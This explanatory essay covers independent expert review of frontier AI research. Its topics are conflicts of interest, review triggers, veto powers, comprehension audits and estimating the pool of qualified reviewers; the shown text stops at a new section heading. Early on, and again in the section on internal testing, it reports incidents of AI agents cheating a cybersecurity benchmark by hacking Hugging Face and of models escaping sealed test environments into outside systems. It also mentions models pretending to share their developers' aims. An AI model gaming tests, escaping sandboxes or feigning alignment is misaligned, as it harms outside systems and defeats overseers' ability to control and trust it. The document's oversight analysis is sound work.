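# Independent Expert Review of Advanced AI Research and the Problem of Conflicts of Interest

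## Expertise, independence and conflicts of interest

Independent expert review of advanced AI research means asking specialists outside a research team to examine and judge its work, or its claims that the work is safe. A group of experts that does this is a review body. Some review bodies form to consider one question and then dissolve. Others are standing panels with fixed members and terms, like the scientific panels on AI that the European Union and the United Nations have set up. Much advanced AI research takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

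Those companies also test their own models, often with more knowledge of them than any outsider has. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government report, nonetheless says self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts that outside assessors can confirm a safety claim, assess it with an independent method and add expertise.

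The question became urgent in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both incidents. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

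### Review bodies and their neighbours

Existing research ethics committees are not set up to judge the safety of AI research. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) protects the people researchers experiment on, and an experiment on a model may involve no human subjects. Under US federal rules, the committee should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which are a large part of the worry about AI. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, SACHRP, which advises the US health department, urged these committees to look for risks to bystanders as well. That would widen their remit but would not make them judges of AI safety.

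Journal peer review usually happens after the experiments are over. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, considered it a better check on the results of particular projects than on the direction and significance of research as a whole. A review body can assess that direction and significance before the work goes further.

An auditor more closely resembles an expert review body. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which assures others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit therefore needs a standard or a specific claim to check against, but they concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria and that developers' claims are often vague. As a result, outside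 reviewers often have to decide what evidence would be good enough as well as whether the company has it. The two roles can overlap, since a group of experts that audits a developer's safety claims is also a review body.

A regulator has legal power over the company. In a June 2026 proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei separated testing from regulation. Qualified third parties would test models, and a government agency could block or withdraw those that posed unacceptable risk. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to complement regulation rather than replace it.

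### What a conflict of interest is

The usual account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where companies and researchers have long depended on each other. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) for the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. Thompson's own 2009 wording is a little stricter, requiring circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk", which excludes trivial ties and uninformed suspicion.

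The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work. For a doctor, this is the patient's welfare, and for a reviewer of AI research, it is a correct and candid judgement of the research. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Most of them are respectable, but they become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest.

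Conflicts of interest can be financial or professional. A financial stake is pay, shares, contracts, grants or other money that depends on the outcome of the review or on the party under review. A professional stake is a career, reputation, research agenda or friendship that depends on either. Conflict rules concentrate on money because, according to the committee, it is easier to count and regulate, whether or not it corrupts more. The committee added that medical companies exert influence mainly through money because they cannot hand out professional rewards such as scientific prizes. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, where frontier developers control access to the models that evaluators need for their next piece of work. Brundage and colleagues warn of implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise this access. Medical conflict rules copied without changes would probably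 not cover professional stakes well enough.

Both definitions describe a situation, so a reviewer who owns shares in the company under review has a conflict of interest as soon as she joins the panel, even if she goes on to condemn the company's work. Experts often take offence at this and reply that money would never sway them. They may be right, but nobody can check, because motives are hard to establish from outside, a thorough inquiry would invade people's privacy, and the experts themselves may not know. The National Academies committee pointed to research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers do not know that their behaviour has changed.

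Other experts ask their critics to ignore the shareholding and judge the review on its merits. Most readers can't do that, which is why they wanted an expert, and those who can may find a mistake only after it has done damage. Conflict rules are meant to protect both the expert's judgement and public confidence in it, and an expert's ties can raise doubts whatever the quality of the findings. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned the independence of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, as The Straits Times reported.

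Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. Thompson grades them by how likely the interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow. The likelihood rises with the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's latitude. Latitude matters a good deal for AI. A reviewer who must decide without agreed criteria whether a company's safety argument is good enough has far more room to favour the company than a technician who follows a fixed protocol, so the same shareholding is a more serious conflict for the reviewer.

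A reviewer who has promised a developer confidentiality may then find a danger that the public ought to know about. The National Academies committee would class this as a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest, because she has two legitimate duties and no improper temptation. Conflict-of-interest rules won't help her much, but publication terms settled before the review might.

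Review bodies can manage the remaining conflicts through disclosure, recusal or waivers. Disclosure means declaring an interest, publicly or to the body's managers. Recusal means stepping aside from a particular discussion or vote because of an interest. A waiver lets a conflicted expert take part because the body judges the expertise necessary. Thompson considers disclosure necessary but usually insufficient, because the people who receive it may be unable to assess it or act on it, and sometimes they become more trusting when they should be wary. He also gives the classic case for a waiver, in which the scientist who discovered and patented a treatment may have to help design its clinical trial for the results to be valid. Even then, he suggests, a patent holder might advise on dosage without leading the trial.

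### Independent of whom?

Independence in expert review usually means independence from the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a coalition of evaluation groups with more than 100 signatories, set a minimum standard in September: no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Accenture is the obvious hard case because, as Tom's Guide noted, it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) nevertheless named the consultancy as an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer with access close to an employee's.

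METR refuses developers' money and relies largely on donations, so a sceptic can still question its independence from its donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires, their foundations and a revolving door of staff tie the Forum's members to the AI industry. The paper is polemical, and sharing a donor does not prove that organisations share conclusions. But the follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), makes a narrower complaint that a review body could act on. It says that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

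Reviewers may also depend on a state, and states have their own interests in AI. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public evaluation bodies from nine countries and the EU, presents its shared methods as a way to build trust and support confident adoption, so it has a goal beyond evaluation, though a respectable one. METR's backers include the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so METR can be free of developers' money and still receive money from a government.

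Independence from one's own research agenda is the hardest kind to police. In July 2025 the same UK institute criticised many tests for "scheming", in which researchers look for signs that a model secretly misbehaves, because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts how the institute compared these tests with ape-language studies of the 1970s, whose researchers misread anecdotes about signing chimpanzees because the prospect of talking to apes excited them. In AI, a research agenda can bias a reviewer towards alarm as well as approval, because a scientist who has built a career on a particular danger has a reason to find it.

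### Why the expertise comes with a stake

Most of these problems are hard for a review body to avoid because there are few competent reviewers without ties to the developers. The field is young, a few companies dominate it, and much of what a reviewer needs to know about training and safeguarding a frontier model is not public. People learn it by working at a developer or closely with one, and the experience that makes them good reviewers tends to leave them with shares, friends or career prospects there.

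Brundage and colleagues observe that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier developers and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees cannot always sell their equity quickly, because many of the companies are private. In January 2026, the same paper estimated from public information that probably only a few hundred full-time staff were dedicated to safety evaluation outside the developers, with roughly 21 to 50 people at METR and over 100 technical staff at the UK institute. These rough figures will have changed since. The developers also recruit from this pool. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that auditing needs, and that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

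Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, is a fair example. He spent seven years at OpenAI, left in October 2024, and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. Its donors include current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, people who, he told Kahn, "know where the bodies are buried". He and these donors have valuable knowledge that comes from the companies he wants others to audit.

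Medicine has had the same difficulty, even with far more experts to choose from. *Subtle hand of interest*, an older newspaper article in The Independent, reports that when the *New England Journal of Medicine* refused articles by authors with financial conflicts, it found it almost impossible to publish editorials on some subjects. In dermatology, every possible author had research money from a company, a consultancy or shares.

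### Three responses

A review body can accept experts who have conflicts of interest and manage those conflicts, train outsiders to judge the work, or pay for a separate profession of reviewers. Most review bodies will combine these approaches, but each has different drawbacks.

Managing conflicts of interest is the fastest way to bring in the best-informed reviewers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, require everyone else on the audit to disclose any such holdings, and let recent employees of developers work as subcontractors with a narrow technical remit. But the review body gives up some independence, and it can no longer reassure a suspicious public simply by saying that its reviewers have no conflicts. It must also supervise those reviewers, because in Thompson's view managing conflicts without sustained, independent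 oversight amounts to permitting them, and unconflicted supervisors are also scarce in a small field. The rules may also miss important ties. Bak-Coleman complains that the employment check in AEF-1 overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, all of which are common in a small labour market.

Training outsiders protects independence, but it takes time and sacrifices some depth. The goal is interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge a specialist field competently without being able to do its research. That may not be enough for the hardest questions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators who can tell when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. A newcomer could easily miss that. Many of the teachers will also be insiders with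 stakes of their own, and developers will want to hire successful trainees. Brundage suggested to Kahn that mixed "dream teams" of auditors, security testers, safety researchers and academics share the work, so that nobody has to know everything.

A separate profession would give reviewers a career that does not depend on the developers. Brundage and colleagues envisage accredited auditors under an oversight body like the one the US created for company auditors after the Enron scandal. This is the slow and expensive option. In one partnership alone, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity.

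Assessors can also have a conflict of interest because of who pays them. Many assessment organisations are small enough to become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Auditors in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to their independence when it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to keep each one at 10%, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. There is little evidence on how well such schemes work, and the paper recommends urgent research into which would be adequate, but does not yet recommend any of them.

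## Deciding what is reviewed and what the reviewers can stop

Independent funding does little for reviewers who see the work too late or have no power to stop it. Anyone who sets up a review body has to decide what it will review, what triggers a review, who convenes the reviewers, and whether they can advise on, delay or forbid the work. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, complained that earlier calls for AI review boards, including a 2013 paper by Yampolskiy and Fox, left out the practical work of designing one.

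### The stage at which review happens

Publication is the easiest stage to review, because researchers already submit their papers to referees. The NeurIPS conference adopted ethics guidelines in 2021, and that year it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). In 2023, the chairs of ICLR, another leading AI conference, screened 190 papers flagged for ethical concerns. But rejection by a conference or journal can at most slow the spread of a dangerous finding, and a company can avoid this review by not publishing.

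Funders can step in before the work starts. Many already ask applicants about the impact of their research, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the criteria mostly mention benefits, so applicants have little incentive to report possible harms.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020, asks about harms directly, and the funder holds back the grant until the review is complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers applying to a large AI grant programme at the university submit a short statement with their proposal. It sets out the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and the design decisions that will reduce them. The programme selects proposals on merit and sends the ESR only those it would like to fund. At least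 two academics read each proposal, including one from the project's broad field and one with a complementary perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals. The panel then either recommends a project for funding or asks the researchers to respond to its comments.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones for a response, and eventually recommended every project. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants and heard back from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

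This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers were reporting on themselves, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues were also evaluating a process they had designed, although outsiders conducted the interviews. A survey of researchers also can't show whether their projects did less harm.

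One published case suggests a panel may settle for promises. A team developing a sensor for stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments might misuse it, but offered no specific design features to prevent this. When the panel asked for some, the team described how it would protect the data but did not address what might happen once the technology left the laboratory. The panel recommended the project after the researchers promised to explain its privacy features in every paper about it.

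By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risks were bias, found in 80% of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, found in 61%. A panel can often foresee such risks from a project description, but a frontier model's abilities are harder to foresee because they sometimes surprise even its developers.

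A body that reviews frontier models has to review them repeatedly as the work develops. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might run a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area). She proposes checkpoints before and after the main training run, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and whenever the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe.

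A single review just before public release would come too late to prevent incidents during internal testing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking part in internal tests. For frontier AI, the decision to use a model internally may well matter more than the decision to release it.

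### What triggers a review

*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* cites evidence that researchers are generally bad at identifying ethics issues in their own work, which makes them poor judges of which of their projects need review. The ESR avoids this problem by reviewing every proposal the programme wants to fund, instead of relying on researchers to volunteer theirs. This is manageable for a few dozen grants a year, but a frontier developer runs far more experiments than any panel could read about.

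Jordan's answer was to sort research by risk, as biosafety committees do. Her AI committee would place each project in one of four groups:

- Group 1 poses no threat to people's welfare or their capacity to make decisions. Her example is software that adjusts a game to its player.
- Group 2 could do limited harm if nobody took precautions in time, as with diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skills.
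- Group 3 could interfere significantly with human welfare or decision-making, so researchers should develop countermeasures alongside the system.
- Group 4 could do irreparable harm for which countermeasures are a distant prospect. Here her example is a superintelligent system that can replicate itself.

This scheme would exempt teaching demonstrations and require researchers only to notify the committee of group 1 work. Group 2 work would need approval before it began, and the riskiest projects would also go to a federal committee. This would let a lot of harmless research go ahead without approval, but it suits single-purpose systems better than general-purpose models. The same language model might adjust a game, diagnose a patient and write code for its own successor, so nobody can assign it to one group by looking at the model alone.

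Another option is to tie reviews to the model's development. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report every quarter, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of worrying abilities. She found precedents in the companies' own safety frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI's called for tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. She would set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for stopping work, so that reviewers have some warning.

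Numerical triggers are easy to check, but they may measure the wrong thing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a researcher who feared that the more concrete a red line became, the less it would relate to the underlying danger. They would instead let outside auditors choose which work to examine, partly at random. If a share *p* of a company's work would fail an audit, the probability that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the failures are independent. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

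Random checks can reveal with little effort that standards have slipped across a company, but they are likely to miss a single dangerous experiment. Large training runs and new internal uses of a model must therefore also trigger a review.

### Who convenes the reviewers

The convener of a review needs access to the research and some authority over the researchers. Organisations that have both often have an interest in the result.

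Genetics offers the fullest precedent for dividing this job. In the mid-1970s, scientists worried that experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, might have unforeseeable effects. Some called for a voluntary moratorium, which according to Jordan brought the issue to public attention. The controls that followed assigned much of the reviewing to institutional biosafety committees at the organisations doing the research. Each committee has at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution, and assesses how dangerous an experiment is and how the laboratory should contain it.

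The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was above these local committees. It had 15 members and operated at the level of the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US biomedical research agency. When a local committee or the NIH thought a project raised serious scientific, ethical, legal or community concerns, the advisory committee held public hearings on it.

Most work didn't need that much attention. The NIH's guidelines divide experiments into six levels. Researchers need approval from both the local committee and the NIH director to give a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. For some genetic changes to rodents, they need only notify the local committee when they begin, and they can buy genetically modified rodents without any review under the guidelines.

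In April 2019 the NIH ended this national review and turned the committee into a forum with a broader remit to discuss the science, safety and ethics of new technologies. The local committees continued, and 1,362 were registered with the NIH that September. Specialists close to the research had been handling the routine cases all along, so the system could continue without national review, its most public part.

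AI reviewers could copy the two layers more easily than the risk scale. Biologists can assess a microbe by its virulence, its infectious dose and the availability of a vaccine. Reviewers have no comparable list for an AI model, and its abilities can change when developers give it a new tool or train it further.

Jordan nevertheless took the biosafety system as her model. She proposed local AI committees at research institutions, under a federal committee that Congress would have to authorise. A local committee would have at least seven members, including experts in AI design and programming and at least one person from outside the institution. It would consider only the risk of harm, not disputes about research methods or the overall value of AI.

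Frontier developers can also convene reviewers themselves. Members of an internal ethics board can see unpublished work, but they may answer to the executives whose plans they are judging. An external board set up as a separate legal entity is less exposed to pressure from those executives, and if the company agrees, a contract can oblige it to follow the board's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put a trust between itself and the board, but it funds the trust and appoints the trustees.

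A government can appoint reviewers without the company's consent, but it may favour some companies over others. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except the one it prefers. A public body that convenes a review therefore needs published criteria that apply to all developers above the same threshold.

### Advice, delay and prohibition

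Advisers have little power if the people they advise can act without them. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years, until the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned. Google dissolved its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it.

Advice carries more weight when the law requires a response. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US agency that oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must give the agency access and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them. A review body that can't get a veto could at least ask for a right to access and a written reply.

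The ESR's power is to delay funding. The grant programme releases no money until the review is complete, but it keeps the final decision and could fund a project against the panel's advice. In the first year, delay was enough to make researchers answer difficult questions. For example, a team building AI tutors had to explain how it would avoid displacing teachers, and committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

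Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her proposed board legal authority to forbid training at a new scale, or the internal use of a model for particular kinds of research. A project would need the approval of a supermajority of the board to pass a checkpoint. She would limit this veto to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic decisions to others, because she worries about concentrating power. She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A board with this power should therefore be expected to refuse approval, perhaps often.

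A board that meets on fixed dates can't deal with a training run that goes wrong overnight. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once through a designated contact. Extending the halt beyond about an hour would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume if nobody had settled the matter sooner. She admits that letting any technical staff member halt a run creates some risk of sabotage, but expects the approval requirement to reduce it.

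Researchers also need a way to challenge a decision to stop their work. Jordan warns that committees without a proper appeals process frustrate researchers, who may start to break the rules deliberately. Bodkin and colleagues would let research teams appeal to a separate review board, but would keep the restrictions in force until it ruled, so that a team could not delay them by appealing.

### Reviewing research done by AI systems

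Most of these designs assume that people do the research and can answer for it, which is becoming less true at frontier developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own figures on how much of their AI agents' work people check. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about 0.0001% or less of agent activity there.

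People still make the go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run, deploy a model or weaken the oversight of agents. Pistillo and colleagues think that companies may soon begin to delegate these to AI as well. Outside reviewers cannot read everything the agents produce, so these decisions seem the best place for them to intervene. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a more modest step, a minimum standard for reporting to government. Officials would learn how far the delegation had gone, but no one would gain new power to stop it.

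A review body could also watch for signs that human oversight is falling behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between how much oversight automated research needs and how much staff achieve, and surveying how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. Bodkin and colleagues object that it is unclear what level of such a measure would indicate excessive risk.

One proposal is to hold comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for research understand it. Auditors working inside the company would select a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The meeting might last 90 minutes. Team members could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to generate answers. Between them, they would have to show a thorough understanding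 of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain the model's inner workings any better than the rest of the industry can.

The team would pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release or internal use of any system that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. If a unit failed repeatedly, it would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. If a team put off the meeting, its work would go on hold until the meeting took place.

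This proposal is attractive because it gives reviewers a specific reason to stop automated research, based on evidence they can obtain in an afternoon. But a team that fully understands a dangerous experiment could still pass the audit. The audit would also usually happen after the team had approved the work, when some of the damage might already be done. Bodkin and colleagues intend the audits to complement safety assessments, and a review body should not accept one in place of the other.

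Other proposals from 2026 would control the pace of research more directly. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, ask policymakers to consider requiring independent evaluation before a company uses a system internally. They also suggest limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These are only options, and the difficult choice of thresholds remains open. Bodkin and colleagues mention an idea from Lifland and colleagues, a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A fixed delay would give a panel time to do its work.

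### Who escapes review, and what it costs everyone else

A review body can review only those who need its convener's money or permission. A Stanford researcher with a grant from elsewhere may never go through the ESR, and a frontier developer certainly won't. Government funders have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Jordan, the US rules on human subjects set out the review steps for research sponsored by 18 federal agencies and departments. A similar rule for AI would not cover companies that pay for their own research.

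Companies can adopt the procedure voluntarily, but they can also abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. Stanford (2023) claimed that several major tech companies were using the ESR as a model, though this is the university's account of its own programme. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make review a condition of receiving some other resource that researchers need, such as permission to hire. At a frontier developer, computing power would be the obvious choice.

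Legislation is a stronger reply because it can reach companies that don't need grants. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But requiring a company to assess its own risks falls short of letting outside reviewers decide what may proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse's board largely avoids the problem of reaching US developers because her scenario has only one project to review. Reaching developers in other countries would require an international agreement, which is partly why both she and Chan's team want research into ways of verifying one.

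Review can also slow harmless work. Jordan notes that critics of existing committees say rigid procedures limit researchers' freedom and add time and cost to their grants. Stanford HAI concedes that new requirements take more time and expertise, and suggests that a funder add one or two people to its existing panels rather than create a separate process.

Sorting projects by risk probably reduces the burden of review. In the ESR's first year, researchers on 25 of the 35 small projects received comments but did not have to respond. Bodkin and colleagues would limit the number of audits and the time any unit had to spend on them. Everyone who answered the ESR's survey was willing to go through the process again, which suggests that the burden was tolerable, though the researchers who resented it most may not have answered. A panel that reviews lightly will sometimes let through a project it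 should have stopped.

Delaying frontier research may be justified even when the work turns out to be harmless, because reviewers can't know that in advance. Chan and colleagues rightly ask policymakers to consider the benefits that slower progress would postpone. A reasonable compromise is to let developers run routine experiments after notifying reviewers, and to require a delay only for large training runs, new internal uses of a model and decisions to reduce human oversight.

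The main designs differ as follows.

| Design | Trigger | Convener | Power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference ethics review | Submission of a paper | Conference organisers | Can refuse publication | Comes after the experiments |
| Ethics and Society Review | Any proposal the programme wants to fund | University panel and funder | Delays the grant; the funder decides | Misses research with other funding |
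| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, until 2019 | Serious concerns raised by a local committee or the NIH | NIH | Public hearings, alongside NIH approval of the riskiest work | AI has no comparable risk scale |
| Jordan's AI committees | The project's risk group | Research institutions, with a federal committee above | Approval before riskier work begins | General-purpose models don't fit one group |
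| Company ethics board | Set by the company or by contract | The company | Usually advice; a contract can make it binding | The company controls the terms |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Checkpoints in training and internal use | US government, under an act of Congress | Veto | Assumes a single national project |
| Comprehension audits, from Bodkin and colleagues | Auditors' choice, partly random | The company or a regulator | Pauses use and release after a failure | Test understanding rather than safety |
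| Evaluation before internal use, from Chan and colleagues | Internal deployment of a frontier system | Government, possibly through private auditors | Could become a condition of deployment | Thresholds still undecided |

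## Finding qualified reviewers who have no stake

Even a review body with the power to stop research needs members qualified to judge that research. Each of its membership rules may look reasonable, but together they can leave too few candidates to fill a panel. Organisers should therefore estimate how many people would be eligible before they settle the rules.

### Estimating the pool

A simple way to do this is to use a funnel that starts with everyone who has the necessary skill and removes those who fail each requirement in turn. The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate the real pool.

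| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill to review frontier AI research | | 1,000 |
| Works outside the frontier developers | 40% | 400 |
| Has no shares in a developer and no recent pay from one | 60% | 240 |
| Has no grants or computing power from a developer | 50% | 120 |
| Is available | 25% | 30 |

Each percentage must describe only the people still in the funnel. Percentages of the original 1,000 would make the result too high or too low. For example, if all 600 people inside the developers have shares or pay from them, the 240 outsiders who have neither make up 24% of the original 1,000. Applying that 24% to the 400 outsiders would give 96 people instead of 240, because it would remove the insiders twice.

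Grants could produce the opposite error. Perhaps 80% of the original 1,000 people have no company grant, since developers' own staff rarely need one. Applying that 80% to the remaining 240 would leave 192 people instead of 120, because many of the 240 are academics, who are the most likely to have grants.

Small errors in the percentages also multiply. Raising all four by ten points would leave about 74 people, and lowering them by ten points would leave only nine, so organisers should publish a range. They should also check which fields the remaining people work in, since 30 cybersecurity specialists could not review a biology experiment.

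Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly requires evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models. They also shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is looser than the funnel's because it covers only the company under review. More people would qualify, but someone with OpenAI shares could judge Anthropic and might gain from a harsh verdict. A standing panel that reviews several developers needs the funnel's stricter test.

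Few of the percentages are based on real figures. The evidence is best for the number of people outside the developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred full-time safety evaluation staff, which is close to the funnel's 400. Their estimate leaves out most academics, however, and may include staff who lack the skill to judge a whole research programme.

### Company money in academic research

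Many academics, the obvious outside reviewers, work with company money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this funding with the tobacco industry's. In the 1950s, US cigarette makers responded to evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by setting up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have given independent scientists more than $130 million. Most of the money funded work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, and some funded research attributing lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

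Abdalla and Abdalla looked at who paid for AI conferences. NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for such a company. These findings show how close the companies were to the field, but they don't measure bias. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies meant to distort research, because they had no internal documents like those that lawsuits forced tobacco firms to release. The tobacco case does show that a funder can influence a field by choosing which questions get studied, which would affect even a reviewer who has never had a company grant.

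*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound, since authors do not always acknowledge their funders.

Collaboration is more common than direct funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked author affiliations on 58,687 papers about natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. They found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Company authors alone wrote 2.68%, so about a quarter of the papers had both company and non-company affiliations. The field's main association, the ACL, had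 no compulsory conflict-of-interest statement, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggested adding a checkbox to the submission form.

None of these figures can be used directly in the funnel, because they are percentages of papers and the funnel uses percentages of people. If 28% of papers had a company author, every paper had five authors, and company ties fell at random, only about 6% of authors would have one. But ties build up over a career. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of company funding, 65% of researchers with ten papers would have had company money at least once. The published studies can't confirm or rule out the funnel's 50%. A review body would learn more by listing candidates and checking their CVs and acknowledgements by hand.

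Screening should not rely on what candidates declare. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) covers a neighbouring field, and its researchers verified every tie themselves. One paper in five disclosed a tie to industry, but half had one. Counting the ties of reviewers and editors as well, probably only one paper in five was independent of industry throughout. The sample was modest and limited to prominent papers, so the same numbers may not apply to AI. Still, a screen based on these disclosures would have passed 80% of the papers, when only about 50% should have passed.

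Inviting the most cited researchers would make the problem worse, because it would unintentionally favor those with company funding. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no funding. Companies funded 10% of papers from 2018 to 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and 39% had no funding. On those figures, company-funded papers would make up about 30% of the highly cited ones.

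### Shares, computing power and job moves

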